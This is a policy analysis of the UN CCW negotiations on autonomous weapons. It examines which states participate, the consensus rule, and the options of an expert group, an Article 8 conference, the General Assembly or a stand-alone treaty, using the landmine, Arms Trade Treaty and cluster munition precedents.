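The general debate on the first morning of the September meeting gives a rough measure of who takes part. Twenty-eight of the 128 parties spoke, and South Africa was the only African state among them. Pakistan and Ukraine did not speak, and neither did Iraq, Lebanon, Mali or Niger, the four parties that are hit by remote strikes but do not carry them out.

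The states that did not speak that morning were not necessarily indifferent. Pakistan has spoken often at other sessions, and Mali and Niger belonged to the African group, for which Algeria had called for negotiations the week before. But a group statement cannot replace a delegate in the room when wording is negotiated late at night. South Africa's delegate hoped for stronger participation by African parties and acknowledged the importance of the sponsorship programme, which pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel to Geneva.

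Germany gave that programme €50,000 in 2026. If a visiting delegate spends €350 a day in Geneva and €1,000 on each return flight, attending all 25 days of the seven states' plan, split into three sessions, would cost nearly €12,000. The German money would then pay for four delegates. The European Union's grant of €1.3 million over three years goes to the UN's disarmament office for its work on the convention.

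More meetings would help the large delegations most. The United States suggested in September that the group would need more sessions each year and separate subgroups for legal and technical questions. This makes sense for a complicated subject and would probably improve the drafting. But a government with one diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament work could not attend two subgroups at once, while the American delegation could send a lawyer to one and an engineer to the other.

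### What consensus protects

The best evidence in favor of consensus comes from landmines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out of the Ottawa ban but accepted the CCW's weaker 1996 protocol, which restricts how they lay mines and requires them to use types that a metal detector can find. India's ambassador told the September meeting that India no longer makes undetectable mines and has made its old ones detectable. That helps people who clear minefields, and the Ottawa treaty could not have required it of India.

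Smaller governments also value the consensus rule. Cuba's delegate, whose government accepts the original protocol on mines but not the 1996 version, told the same meeting that attempts to change the rule would be a mistake. Bangladesh called the consensus approach "particularly valuable", even though it wants negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin. Sri Lanka, which also wants a treaty, called consensus important but said it should not be an obstacle to progress.

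Cuba, however, does not need the consensus rule for protection, because it could have stayed out of the 1996 text even if the others had adopted it by a vote. Russia could likewise stay out of any rules on autonomous weapons adopted by a vote. Consensus also lets a government stop others from agreeing on rules among themselves.

The argument that a treaty needs the great powers is only as strong as the chance that they will eventually join one. They joined the protocol on mines because it let them keep the weapon. The United States has accepted a description of autonomous weapons and some principles, but it refuses any binding agreement. If that refusal lasts, the consensus rule keeps the United States in the talks without bringing it closer to a treaty.

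States now also apply the consensus rule to procedure as well as substance. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". A government can now hold up an agenda to win a concession on an unrelated subject, as Russia did over the EU. Panama's delegate said this was using consensus as a veto and urged the parties to look at Article 8 of the convention, which offers a way around it.

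### Where the talks could go next

Supporters of a treaty can wait for the expert group, call a special conference under the convention, move to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves. These options differ most in who can participate fully and who can block a text.

| Route | States that are only struck with a full say | Could Russia or the United States block a text? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group until 2028 | Four of nine | Yes |
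| Article 8 conference | All nine, if they attend | Disputed |
| General Assembly negotiation | All nine | Not if the Assembly allows votes |
| Stand-alone treaty | All nine, if they take part | No |

Russia, the United States, China, India, Britain, Japan and South Korea want to stay with the expert group. So does South Africa, which supports negotiations but warned in September that moving them elsewhere would deepen divisions. For Somalia or Yemen, this is the least promising route until 2028, since neither can block a decision and any text will need American consent. But it is the only one of the four routes that the United States is likely to join, and a modest rule that American forces obeyed could be worth more to Somalis than a strict one they ignored.

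In September, Palestine asked for a conference under Article 8 if the review conference failed to adopt a negotiating mandate, and the review conference did fail to adopt one. Calling an Article 8 conference takes 65 states. The 98 that Stop Killer Robots lists would be enough if they were willing to use this route, though some are only "open" to a protocol. States outside the convention can take full part in such a conference, so Somalia, Libya, Sudan, Syria and Yemen could negotiate without having joined.

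The weakness is the rule for adopting protocols. The convention says that a conference must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which diplomats adopted in 1980 without a vote. Russia would surely argue that this means consensus. Supporters could reply that a conference may set its own rules, but the dispute might take up the first week.

Supporters of a treaty can get around a veto by taking it to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The case also suggests that states hit by remote warfare don't always favour majority rule, since Iran and Syria used consensus to stop a treaty that other governments wanted.

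Ninety-eight votes would be a majority of the Assembly's 193 members even if every other member voted no. But states that support a CCW protocol may not support negotiations in New York. Cuba wants binding rules and calls the CCW the appropriate forum. Austria, which led the resolutions in New York, still asked for a CCW mandate in 2026. Pakistan would also have reason to prefer Geneva, where both it and India have a veto.

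Moving the talks to the General Assembly would not change Russia's view. In separate UN talks on military AI, its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In the Assembly, however, Russia could withhold only its own vote and perhaps those of a few allies. States can still stay out of a treaty that the Assembly adopts. Russia never joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

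A stand-alone treaty would need a state to host the negotiations. When the CCW failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions in November 2006, Norway announced its own process at the end of the conference. In November 2026 the calls for a similar step came mainly from outside government. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, and Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Some former military officials told Reuters that governments should be ready to consider such a process.

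Negotiating a treaty outside Geneva, under a host government, would suit the struck states that find the Geneva talks hardest. The host can set the agenda, invite only governments that accept the treaty's aim, and pay for delegates from Mogadishu or Khartoum. It can also revive provisions that consensus removed, such as limits on targets, and take up the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Somalia would gain a say in the rules, but the United States would probably not sign the treaty. The benefit would depend on whether the treaty shrank the market for autonomous weapons and made their use embarrassing, as the bans on mines and cluster munitions did for those weapons in small wars.

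Supporters of a treaty could start writing one outside the CCW in 2027 and keep attending the expert group's talks in Geneva. Russia and the United States might then lose interest in the CCW, as the owners of cluster munitions did after 2011. But in 2028 the two countries would face governments that could refuse a weak text and still have the outside treaty to pursue.
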